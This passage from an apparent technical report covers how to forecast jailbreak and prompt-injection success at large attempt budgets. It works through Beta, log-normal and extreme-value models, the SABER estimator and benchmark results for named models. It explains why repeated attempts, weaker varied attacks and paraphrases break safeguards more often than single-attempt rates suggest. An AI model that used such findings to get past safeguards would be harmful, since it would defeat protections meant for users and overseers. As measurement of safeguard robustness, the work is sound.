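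The Beta distribution's density near zero is proportional to p^(α − 1), so the unbroken share shrinks roughly as k^(−α) when k is large, which agrees with the approximation in Feng and colleagues. With α at 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by only about a fifth, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many.

To check the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the data from both 2024 studies. The data covered 128 mathematics problems for the Pythia family of small models, and 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark for Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B models. The curve for each problem or request was exponential, as they expected.

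That part of the check is weaker than it looks, because both studies used methods that give a nearly exponential curve for a single request whether or not its attempts were independent. Brown and colleagues estimated success at k attempts from the total number of successes on a problem, regardless of their order. The jailbreaking study, as Feng and colleagues note, used an approximation that compounds each request's own measured rate.

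Better evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, the only attacked model that did not follow the power law. Its shortfall from 100% success shrank faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attacks had broken every request on this model within the permitted number of attempts, and that the distribution of its success rates had no long tail near zero, unlike those of the other models. If even the hardest request has a success rate clearly above zero, the average shortfall must eventually shrink exponentially, as it does for each individual request.

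Judging errors could create the same pattern. If a judge marks even one in a thousand harmless responses as a success, no request's measured success rate will fall below 0.1%.

The theorem depends only on how success rates are distributed near zero, so it doesn't require an exact Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues got good fits only after adding a scale parameter to a similar distribution. The standard versions spread success rates over the whole range from 0 to 1, while most of the measured distributions had a much lower maximum, such as 1% or 10%. The theorem also leaves out requests whose success rate is exactly zero. If any such requests exist, the curve levels off and the power law ends.

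### When the weaker attack overtakes the stronger

Suppose that one attack always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while another works 5% of the time on every request. On a single attempt, the first succeeds four times as often. But with repeated attempts, its cumulative success rate stays at 20%, while the second attack's reaches 23% by the fifth attempt and 99% by the ninetieth. Compounding the average rates would miss this reversal, because it would keep the first attack ahead at any number of attempts.

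The reversal in Feng and colleagues, where random changes to a prompt's text overtook ADV-LLM by 15 attempts against GPT-4.1-mini, fits this pattern. ADV-LLM is a trained model that writes text to append to a harmful request. The gap kept widening after the curves crossed:

| Share of requests broken | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% |
| Random text changes | 83.3% | 92.6% |

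Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, the share of unbroken requests fell by a quarter for ADV-LLM and by more than half for the random changes. If these declines follow a power law over that range, the exponents are about 0.18 and 0.51. At those rates, halving the number of unbroken requests would take about 48 times as many attempts with ADV-LLM and about four times as many with random changes. When Feng and colleagues scored the attacks with a second judge, they found fewer successes, but the implied exponents were similar, at 0.19 and 0.45.

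The single-attempt rate in the Beta model is α/(α + β), while α alone sets the pace at large k. Two attacks can therefore rank one way on the first attempt and the other way on the thousandth. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α means risk rises rapidly with more attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.)

### Fixed attacks against recent models

Published benchmarks with fixed attacks are a fairly clean test of the compounding formula, because the attacker can't learn from failures. Gray Swan takes prompt injections from its public red-teaming competitions, keeps those that work on several models, and runs them unchanged against new models. The benchmark had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios in Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios in its September card for Fable 5.1. The Opus 4.5 figures, reported by The Decoder,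 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts (k) | Measured success within k | Compounding the one-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
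| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, as expected if scenarios differ in difficulty. The gap is also wide in Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker, where 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, but at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in only 23 of 40 scenarios.

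For the most robust models the difference is small, and some of the uncertainty comes from rounding. A reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would compound to between 2.2% and 3.7% over 15 attempts. The 2.0% measured for Opus 5 in July is just below that range. For Fable 5.1, the same calculation gives 0.7% to 2.2%. The measured 1.0% falls inside that range, and Anthropic counted only five successes in 7,124 runs of this model, so the data can't show whether the formula fails for it.

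Yet Fable 5.1's scenarios clearly differ in how easy they are to break. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% of coding scenarios, and no other tool-use scenarios. These differences make compounding inaccurate only once the attacker has made enough attempts to break most of the easy scenarios. After 15 attempts, most of the graphical-interface scenarios were still unbroken.

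The September figures include success within 10 attempts, so the conditional rate can be estimated separately for attempts 2 to 10 and 11 to 15. For Fable 5, the rate is 0.6% on the first attempt, averages about 0.5% over attempts 2 to 10, and falls to about 0.3% over attempts 11 to 15. For Opus 5, the corresponding rates are 0.4%, just under 0.4%, and about 0.25%. Both decline as the theory predicts, though the rates are calculated from rounded figures.

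Never repeating an attack from a fixed set makes at least one success more likely than if repeats were allowed, because each failure leaves one fewer ineffective attack to try. A limited supply of attacks therefore doesn't explain the shortfall by itself. If Gray Swan's calculation excludes repeats, the differences between scenarios must be large enough to outweigh this effect.

The curves also depend on the attacks in the pool. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Gray Swan changed the scenarios and attacks between the two tests, and in September some requests went to an older model because a classifier flagged them.

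The Opus 4.5 results cover enough attempts to test the Beta model too, and it doesn't fit them very well. A Beta distribution that matches the figures for 1 and 100 attempts gives 27.5% at 10 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 33.6%. One that matches the figures for 1 and 10 attempts gives about 85% at 100, but the measured figure was 63%.

A cruder model fits the measurements more closely. It assumes that 37% of scenarios are unbreakable and that every attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success. This gives cumulative success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, almost exactly as measured. Three data points are far too few to establish that unbreakable scenarios exist, and the choice of model greatly affects predictions beyond 100 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the crude model would still give 63%, while the Beta distribution that matches it at 1 and 100 attempts would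 give about 84%.

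## Predicting success at large attempt budgets from small tests

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly takes 1,000 attempts at every request. For the 159 harmful requests that Feng and colleagues took from the HarmBench benchmark, that is 159,000 attempts for each combination of attack and model. Testers would rather make 100 attempts at each request and forecast ASR@1,000 from the results. But any increase in ASR after the 100th attempt comes from requests that had no successes in the first 100, so the forecast depends on the requests for which the test provides the least information.

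### From counts to a forecast

Feng and colleagues call their forecasting method SABER. It starts from the Beta model of the previous section, with a fixed success rate for each request. The tester makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. If the request's rate comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, the probability of exactly s successes is

P(s) = C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

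where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s attempts out of n, and B(x, y) stands for Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all the requests and has a computer find the α and β that make the product largest, a procedure known as maximum likelihood.

The beta-binomial accounts for sampling error in each measured rate. For example, a request that works 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, which would make its measured rate zero. Dividing each count by n and fitting a Beta distribution to the results would be simpler, but it treats every measured rate as exact.

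The last step is to extrapolate. In the Beta model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is nearly proportional to N^(−α) when N is large. Going from n attempts to N therefore multiplies the unbroken share by (n/N)^α, which gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

Suppose attacks broke 60% of requests within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. A tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5. That share falls from 40% to 20%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. Another tenfold increase halves the unbroken share again, so the forecast for 10,000 attempts is 90%.

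Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator, because it starts from a measured success rate. They also tried putting α and β directly into the Beta formula. Anchoring was more accurate in most of their tests, probably because it corrects some of the error when the true distribution isn't quite a Beta. The unanchored version is useful when requests have had different numbers of attempts, as they would in the logs of a public service.

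The forecast is only moderately sensitive to α. In the example, an α of 0.2 would give 75% at 1,000 attempts and an α of 0.4 would give 84%. α matters much more when the tester solves the same formula for N to find how many attempts it takes to break 95% of requests. The answer is about 18,000 if α is 0.4, 102,000 if it is 0.3, and 3.3 million if it is 0.2. Feng and colleagues tested this reverse calculation on three cases and were off by 4% to 19%. But they had measured 200 attempts per request, and the attacks reached 95% within 223 to 484, so they barely had to extrapolate.

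### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 attempts at each request for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They drew 100 of those attempts at random, forecast ASR@1,000 from them, and compared the forecast with the full data. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for their baseline. (Other passages in the paper give 1.25 and 1.8 points for SABER.)

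The baseline takes each request's success rate in the 100 attempts, compounds it over 1,000, and averages the results. Unlike compounding the average rate across requests, this understates the risk, because it assigns a rate of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts and predicts that the request will never break. A request with a true rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of breaking within 1,000.

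The table shows four of the 12 combinations. Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to rewrite harmful requests.

| Attack and model | Measured at 1,000 attempts | Baseline forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

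The baseline is easy to beat, since forecasting 100% for all 12 combinations would have given a smaller average error, 8.1 points. Compounding the average rate would produce the same forecast here, because even the lowest average rate was about 3% per attempt. SABER was still much more accurate than both the baseline and this constant forecast. It also worked with very small tests. In one case, it used 10 attempts per request to forecast 93.1% at 50 attempts, and the measured figure was 93.3%.

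SABER's remaining errors mostly make safeguards look stronger than they are. Its forecast of attack success was too low for nine of the 12 combinations and too high for two. Errors that look small in percentage points can also be large relative to the share of requests that remain unbroken. In the worst case, SABER forecast that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken, but only 11.4% did.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the Beta distribution fitted the counts. It passed in nine of the 12 combinations, failed clearly in two and was borderline in one. They attribute the problems partly to an excess of requests that almost never worked or almost always did. The forecasts for those three combinations were still reasonable, with errors between 0.5 and 6 points.

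### Where to spend a limited number of attempts

Schaeffer and colleagues, who proved the power-law theorem described in the previous section, had already proposed estimating the exponent from the distribution of success rates, rather than following the usual practice of fitting a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes. They sorted requests by measured success rate into logarithmically spaced bins, which were narrower near zero, and put requests with no successes in the lowest bin. They then fitted a scaled Beta distribution to the share of requests in each bin. They reported that this reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold, or equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing for the same accuracy.

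Some of the same researchers later showed that this estimator's binning puts too many requests near zero, so its forecasts for large numbers of attempts come out too low (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*). They replaced the binning with the same beta-binomial fit that SABER uses.

They also explain why fitting a line to the success curve works badly. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are noisier than others. A power law may also hold only for more attempts than the tester has measured. In their comparison, the line often forecast success rates above 100%. As they write it, though, their line assumes that the success rate itself grows as a power of the number of attempts. The power law in the 2024 jailbreaking study can't exceed 100%, so beating this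 line is little evidence that their method would beat that law.

Their other change was to give hard requests more of the attempts. The next attempt always goes to the request with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the request with the fewest attempts. Whether an easy request works 25% or 75% of the time hardly matters for a forecast at 1,000 attempts, because at least one attempt will succeed either way. They derive the best allocation for a simpler estimator, assuming the tester already knows each request's success rate. Their formula implies that requests with a success rate near 1/(2k) should get the most attempts, where k is the number of attempts being forecast. That rate is 0.05% when k is 1,000.

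Choosing requests this way doesn't bias the beta-binomial fit, because each choice depends only on results the tester has already recorded. But the fit is valid only if each request's success rate stays fixed, so Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt.

They tested the combined method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per item at jailbreaking, mathematics and programming. It gave the most accurate forecasts overall, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. They could not isolate how much of the gain on real data came from the allocation, so they turned to simulations. In one, they spread the success rates of 64 items evenly between 0 and 100%, allowed 256 attempts in total, and forecast success within 1,000 attempts. Converted from squared errors, the typical errors were:

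| Estimator | Equal attempts per item | More attempts on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Binned Beta (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

Most of the improvement comes from the better fit. That fit has an advantage in the simulation because the rates are spread evenly, and an even spread is itself a Beta distribution (with α and β both 1). For the beta-binomial, the error ranges for the two ways of allocating attempts overlap.

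Adaptive allocation helps most when a set contains many easy requests and a few very hard ones. If nearly all the requests are hard, there are few attempts to save on easy ones, and the rule spreads attempts almost evenly. A strong safeguard makes nearly all requests hard, so adaptive allocation should help least when testing one.

Adding requests may help more than adding attempts per request. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. The split made little difference on their real data, which had only 159 requests. The average error was 2.27 points with 200 attempts at each of 40 requests and 2.15 points with 50 attempts at each of 159.

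### Requests that may never break

Feng and colleagues extended the Beta model to allow for unbreakable requests, giving a share π of requests a success rate of zero, but they did not test this extension. Statisticians call such a model a zero-inflated Beta.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with their fixed-prompt attack against the self-assessing safeguard SAGE. They used data from a different round of tests than those described earlier.

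| Model | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted value at 100 | Forecast at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

For all three models, the forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts was lower than the rate Zhang and colleagues had already measured at 100. They reasonably refused to draw any conclusion about larger numbers of attempts.

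They blame the shape of the data. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and a single Beta distribution could not represent both groups. Their fitting method, the method of moments, probably made the fit worse. It chooses parameters to match summary figures such as the mean and variance. A request that breaks 95 times in 100 affects those figures far more than one that breaks twice, but the forecast depends on the requests that rarely break. Maximum likelihood might have done better on the same data.

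Chance is a more likely cause of the miss on Gemma, because only 8 requests broke in a second run of the same test. Two peaks can't explain it, because the first run's 22 successes were spread over 15 requests, so no request broke more than 8 times in 100 attempts.

π is hard to estimate even with a model that fits the data well. A request with a 0.01% success rate has a 99% chance of failing on all of its first 100 attempts, so a small test usually can't distinguish it from one that never succeeds. Over 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Extra attempts on requests that haven't yet succeeded help when those that can succeed do so fairly often. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half the requests succeeded 30% of the time and half never did. Their ordinary beta-binomial fit overestimated success when every request got the same number of attempts,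 and it approached the true figure of 50% much faster when requests that hadn't yet succeeded got more.

### Whether the exponent stays constant

SABER also assumes that α stays the same beyond the measured range, so that every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the unbroken share by the same factor. Two physics-inspired papers from 2026 dispute this.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reported a crossover from power-law to exponential growth in success, after which the number of unbroken requests falls much faster.

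Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there was no fixed power law to begin with and that the crossover comes from testing a limited number of requests. The argument rests on a "trap model", borrowed from the physics of glass, in which a system must get over a barrier to escape from a stable state. Here the stable state is refusing. The attacker makes random alterations to a prompt, and the probability that one reply to an altered prompt is harmful is

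p = e^(−a − h/T), capped at 1.

The baseline barrier a belongs to the request. The extra barrier h depends on the alteration and is drawn at random each time, and T is the sampling temperature. Five parameters describe a given model under a given attack:

- the average height of the baseline barrier
- how much the baseline barrier varies between requests
- how susceptible the model is to altered prompts on a typical request
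- how much that susceptibility varies between requests
- how strongly a request's baseline barrier and its susceptibility are correlated.

The full model covers attackers who draw several replies from each altered prompt, which is the division of attempts between wordings and completions discussed earlier. With one reply per alteration, the forecast needs only two numbers. A request's average success rate is e^(−E), where E is its overall barrier, and E is roughly normally distributed across requests with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The success rates themselves therefore follow a log-normal distribution, and

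ASR@N ≈ 1 − (average over requests of exp(−N × e^(−E))).

The log-normal and the Beta differ mainly in how many extremely hard requests they imply. The log-normal implies fewer, because its density falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero. As attempts accumulate, the log-normal's exponent keeps rising, roughly with the logarithm of N, while the Beta's rises at first and then settles at α.

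Biroli measured the exponent at different points for Qwen 2.5 7B, using 400 harmful requests. One of the two judges flagged far more replies as harmful than the other.

| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, lenient judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Exponent, strict judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The exponent had not levelled off by 3,000 attempts under either judge. If it had stayed at 0.24 after 100 attempts with the strict judge, 44% of the requests still unbroken at that point would be expected to survive to 3,000. The measured exponents imply about 22%. A rising exponent would also explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low.

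Biroli then used data on 100 altered prompts per request to forecast success for up to 10,000. With the lenient judge, the log-normal forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, while the Beta forecasts were off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9, respectively. With the strict judge, the log-normal forecasts were within about 7%, while the Beta forecasts were off by factors of 1.5 and 1.7. The log-normal also did better when Biroli fitted both on half the requests and forecast the other half.

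These results are better evidence for the log-normal shape than for the claim that a small test is enough. The data included 300 replies to each of the 100 altered prompts, or 30,000 replies per request, which is three times the 10,000 attempts being forecast. By contrast, SABER's forecasts for 1,000 attempts used only 100.

As with Llama 3 8B in the previous section, the curve for a finite set of requests eventually becomes exponential if even the hardest request has a success rate above zero. A larger set usually includes harder requests, which delays this crossover. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the crossover did come later in larger subsets.

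However, this evidence depends on which judge scored the replies. With the lenient judge, the crossover on Qwen 2.5 3B came at about 110 attempts. A human reviewer read a sample of 97 replies that only the lenient judge had flagged, all to the 20 hardest requests, and found that two were harmful. The crossover on this model therefore mostly reflects the judge's false alarms, which kept the measured success rate of every hard request above a minimum level. With the strict judge, there was no crossover within 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law implies one at around 20,000. Biroli used new data rather than reanalysing the results of Halder and colleagues, so it is uncertain whether the same explanation applies to theirs.

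The trap model has been fitted only to open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the forecasts to 10,000 attempts cover just two of them. Most of the experiments altered prompts by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which requires access to the model's internals. Random changes to the prompt's characters gave the same general pattern with different fitted parameters. Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step, since their attempts aren't independent.

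Like the Beta, the log-normal has difficulty with unbreakable requests because it gives every request some chance of breaking. When Biroli required both judges to agree, 43 of the 400 requests survived all 10,000 attempts on Qwen 2.5 7B. The data can't show whether those requests are unbreakable or just very hard. In a test of 200 HarmBench requests on Qwen 2.5 3B, 86 remained unbroken after 1,950 attempts according to the strict judge. The log-normal, the Beta and a simple power law all forecast that result about equally well, so the test didn't show which law was more accurate.

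### How far forecasts can diverge

The choice of distribution can matter far more than any error in fitting it. The table below compares three invented sets of requests, with parameters chosen to give the same success rates at 10 and 100 attempts. The first set follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.17 and β = 31.7. The second follows a log-normal distribution with a median success rate of 0.09% (μ = 7, σ = 2). In the third, 60% of requests are unbreakable and the rest follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.79 and β = 59.9.

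| Attempts | Beta | Log-normal | Beta with 60% unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 57% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 88% | 39% |

The small difference at one attempt would be hard to detect with a couple of hundred requests, so a tester who had success rates only up to 100 attempts could defend any forecast from 39% to 88% for 10,000 attempts. Testing up to 1,000 attempts would narrow the range considerably, because the three curves are about 10 points apart by then. It would also take ten times as many attempts, although a tester can reduce that number by no longer retrying a request once an attempt succeeds.

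## Forecasting the most dangerous prompt among many

A public chatbot receives many different prompts, most of them only once. Whether any of a million prompts gets a harmful answer can depend on the few most effective ones, and a test of a thousand prompts may include none of those. The forecasts in the previous section extrapolated from counts of successes, so this method cannot be used if every test attempt fails.

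Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this problem by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the per-attempt success rate for that exact wording. A prompt that has failed every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. A developer who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply without seeing the model produce it.

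### Three measures of risk

For any set of prompts, Jones and colleagues, who call a prompt a query, define three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set.
- Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply if someone sends each prompt once, found by compounding the prompts' individual probabilities.

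The measures can disagree widely, as two invented sets of 10,000 prompts show:

| Measure | Every prompt at 0.01% | One prompt at 90%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 90% |
| Behavior frequency (threshold 50%) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |

An attacker who tries every prompt in the first set will probably succeed, but no single prompt is worth passing on to another attacker. In the second set, an attacker who finds the one effective prompt can reuse it.

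### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough value for Q(1,000) but no direct measurement of Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

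log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a. Converted back, this makes −log Q(n) proportional to n^(1/a), which is a power law.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the line passes through one in a million (10^−6) for the tenth-highest prompt and one in 10,000 (10^−4) for the highest. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it keeps doing so:

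| One prompt in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (in the test) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (in the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

The forecast is very sensitive to small changes in the line. If the line passed through 0.1% instead of 0.01% at one in 1,000, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 18%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. One of them, the Gumbel, has a tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it by a loose analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so the method should be judged by how well it forecasts.

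### Tests on generated and real prompts

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for information about it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all now several generations old. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, while the baseline they compared it with fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They call the baseline log-normal because it makes −log p log-normal. Biroli's law in the previous section makes p itself log-normal, so the baseline's results are not evidence against Biroli's law.

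The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (up to 500,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but most forecasts of worst-query risk did better, with 72% landing within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were also tiny, because each was the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, and a model can give the same information in many other ways.

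They ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each of 10,000 prompts per substance, they sampled at least 100 replies and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error in worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. Part of the improvement over the main test comes from the narrower range of probabilities, since a few hundred replies are too few to measure a probability much below 1%.

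The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, and the baseline did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, but even a forecast of exactly Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The method therefore errs on the side of caution, at least on these prompts.

It did the opposite on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tried, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050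 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. First, the test includes a random selection of prompts, which adds noise, and the usual way of assigning ranks to the scores makes that noise push forecasts up on average. Second, if the tail curves, the line can be too high or too low. Third, if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that deployment contains, the forecast will be too low. Jones and colleagues largely avoided this third problem by design, because their prompts for each substance were independent samples from one model following one instruction, whereas real users follow no common instruction.

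Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast works. They tested this on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. Fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the highest probability of a leak.

### Measuring very small probabilities cheaply

Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence is cheap but misses most harmful replies, while sampling thousands of replies per prompt is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the cost. They alter the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse, sample replies from this unsafe copy, and have a judge mark the harmful ones. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

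estimated probability = average of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy), counting harmless replies as zero.

If the copy produces a certain harmful reply once in 100 attempts and the original once in a million, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful reply. The estimate is right on average for any copy that can produce everything the original can. But if the copy rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original produces most often, a small sample will usually give an estimate that is too low. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the copy that should give the least variable estimates, partly by blending it with the original.

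On five open-weight models, the method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. The judge's false alarms can also swamp very small probabilities, as they did in Biroli's tests.

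*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach rare outputs without an unsafe copy of the model. The method uses a chain of samples that drifts toward more extreme outputs, then corrects for the drift. The experiments concerned the readability of text from a small story-writing model, so the method's value for safeguards is still untested.

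Because their estimates take little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. On Llama 3.1 8B, one request had an elicitation probability of about one in eight million in its original wording and 28% in its most effective paraphrase. In a subset of 100 requests, 11% produced at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts with the original wording, and 61% did with the most effective paraphrase.

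### Whether prompts are independent draws

Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ. If n prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution,

P(at least one prompt exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

This is the same compounding formula, applied to finding a dangerous prompt instead of getting a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues used it to forecast risk on unseen prompts. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, and the forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70% at several thresholds.

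The test was easier than it sounds because the paraphrases appear to have been split at random, without keeping those of the same request together. With 25 paraphrases per request, the chance that all of a request's paraphrases landed in the deployment set is 0.7^25, or about 0.01%, so almost every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of a request that had already been measured. Holding out whole requests would have shown whether the forecast works for new ones. Because F is taken directly from the test data, the forecast also assigns zero probability to a prompt more dangerous than the worst one tested, which is the case the line through the top ten is meant to cover.

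The assumption of a fixed prompt distribution matters as much as independence. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often randomly generated prompts make models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. The procedure finds the prompts with the longest responses, generates variations that do at least as well, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. The procedure worked with as few as 200 evaluations, and the researchers applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and open-weight models. The estimates varied substantially depending on which model's vocabulary they used to generate the prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

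### Clusters and the extremal index

Attackers often send many rewordings of the same request. If one of them is dangerous, the others are more likely to be dangerous too, so high scores cluster. Hydrologists see the same clustering in rivers, where one storm can cause several days of flooding.

They measure clustering with the extremal index θ, which lies between 0 and 1. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison (2012), in *Modelling Time Series Extremes*, explain that extremes come in clusters with an average size of 1/θ, and that the highest of n observations behaves like the highest of nθ independent ones. For prompts, the formula becomes

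P(at least one prompt exceeds τ) ≈ 1 − F(τ)^(nθ).

One example is a flood that occurs ten times per millennium on average. If the floods are independent, there is a 37% chance of none in the next century. If θ is 1/10, the average is still ten per millennium, but the floods tend to arrive together, and the chance of none in the next century rises to about 90%.

*Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes a simple way to estimate θ by dividing the number of clusters by the number of observations above the threshold.

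The estimate of θ in *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* is easy to apply to prompts. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests in ten wordings each and finds that 20 of the 1,000 prompts have an elicitation probability above 1%. If those 20 prompts belong to four requests, there are four clusters, and the estimate is 4/20, or 0.2.

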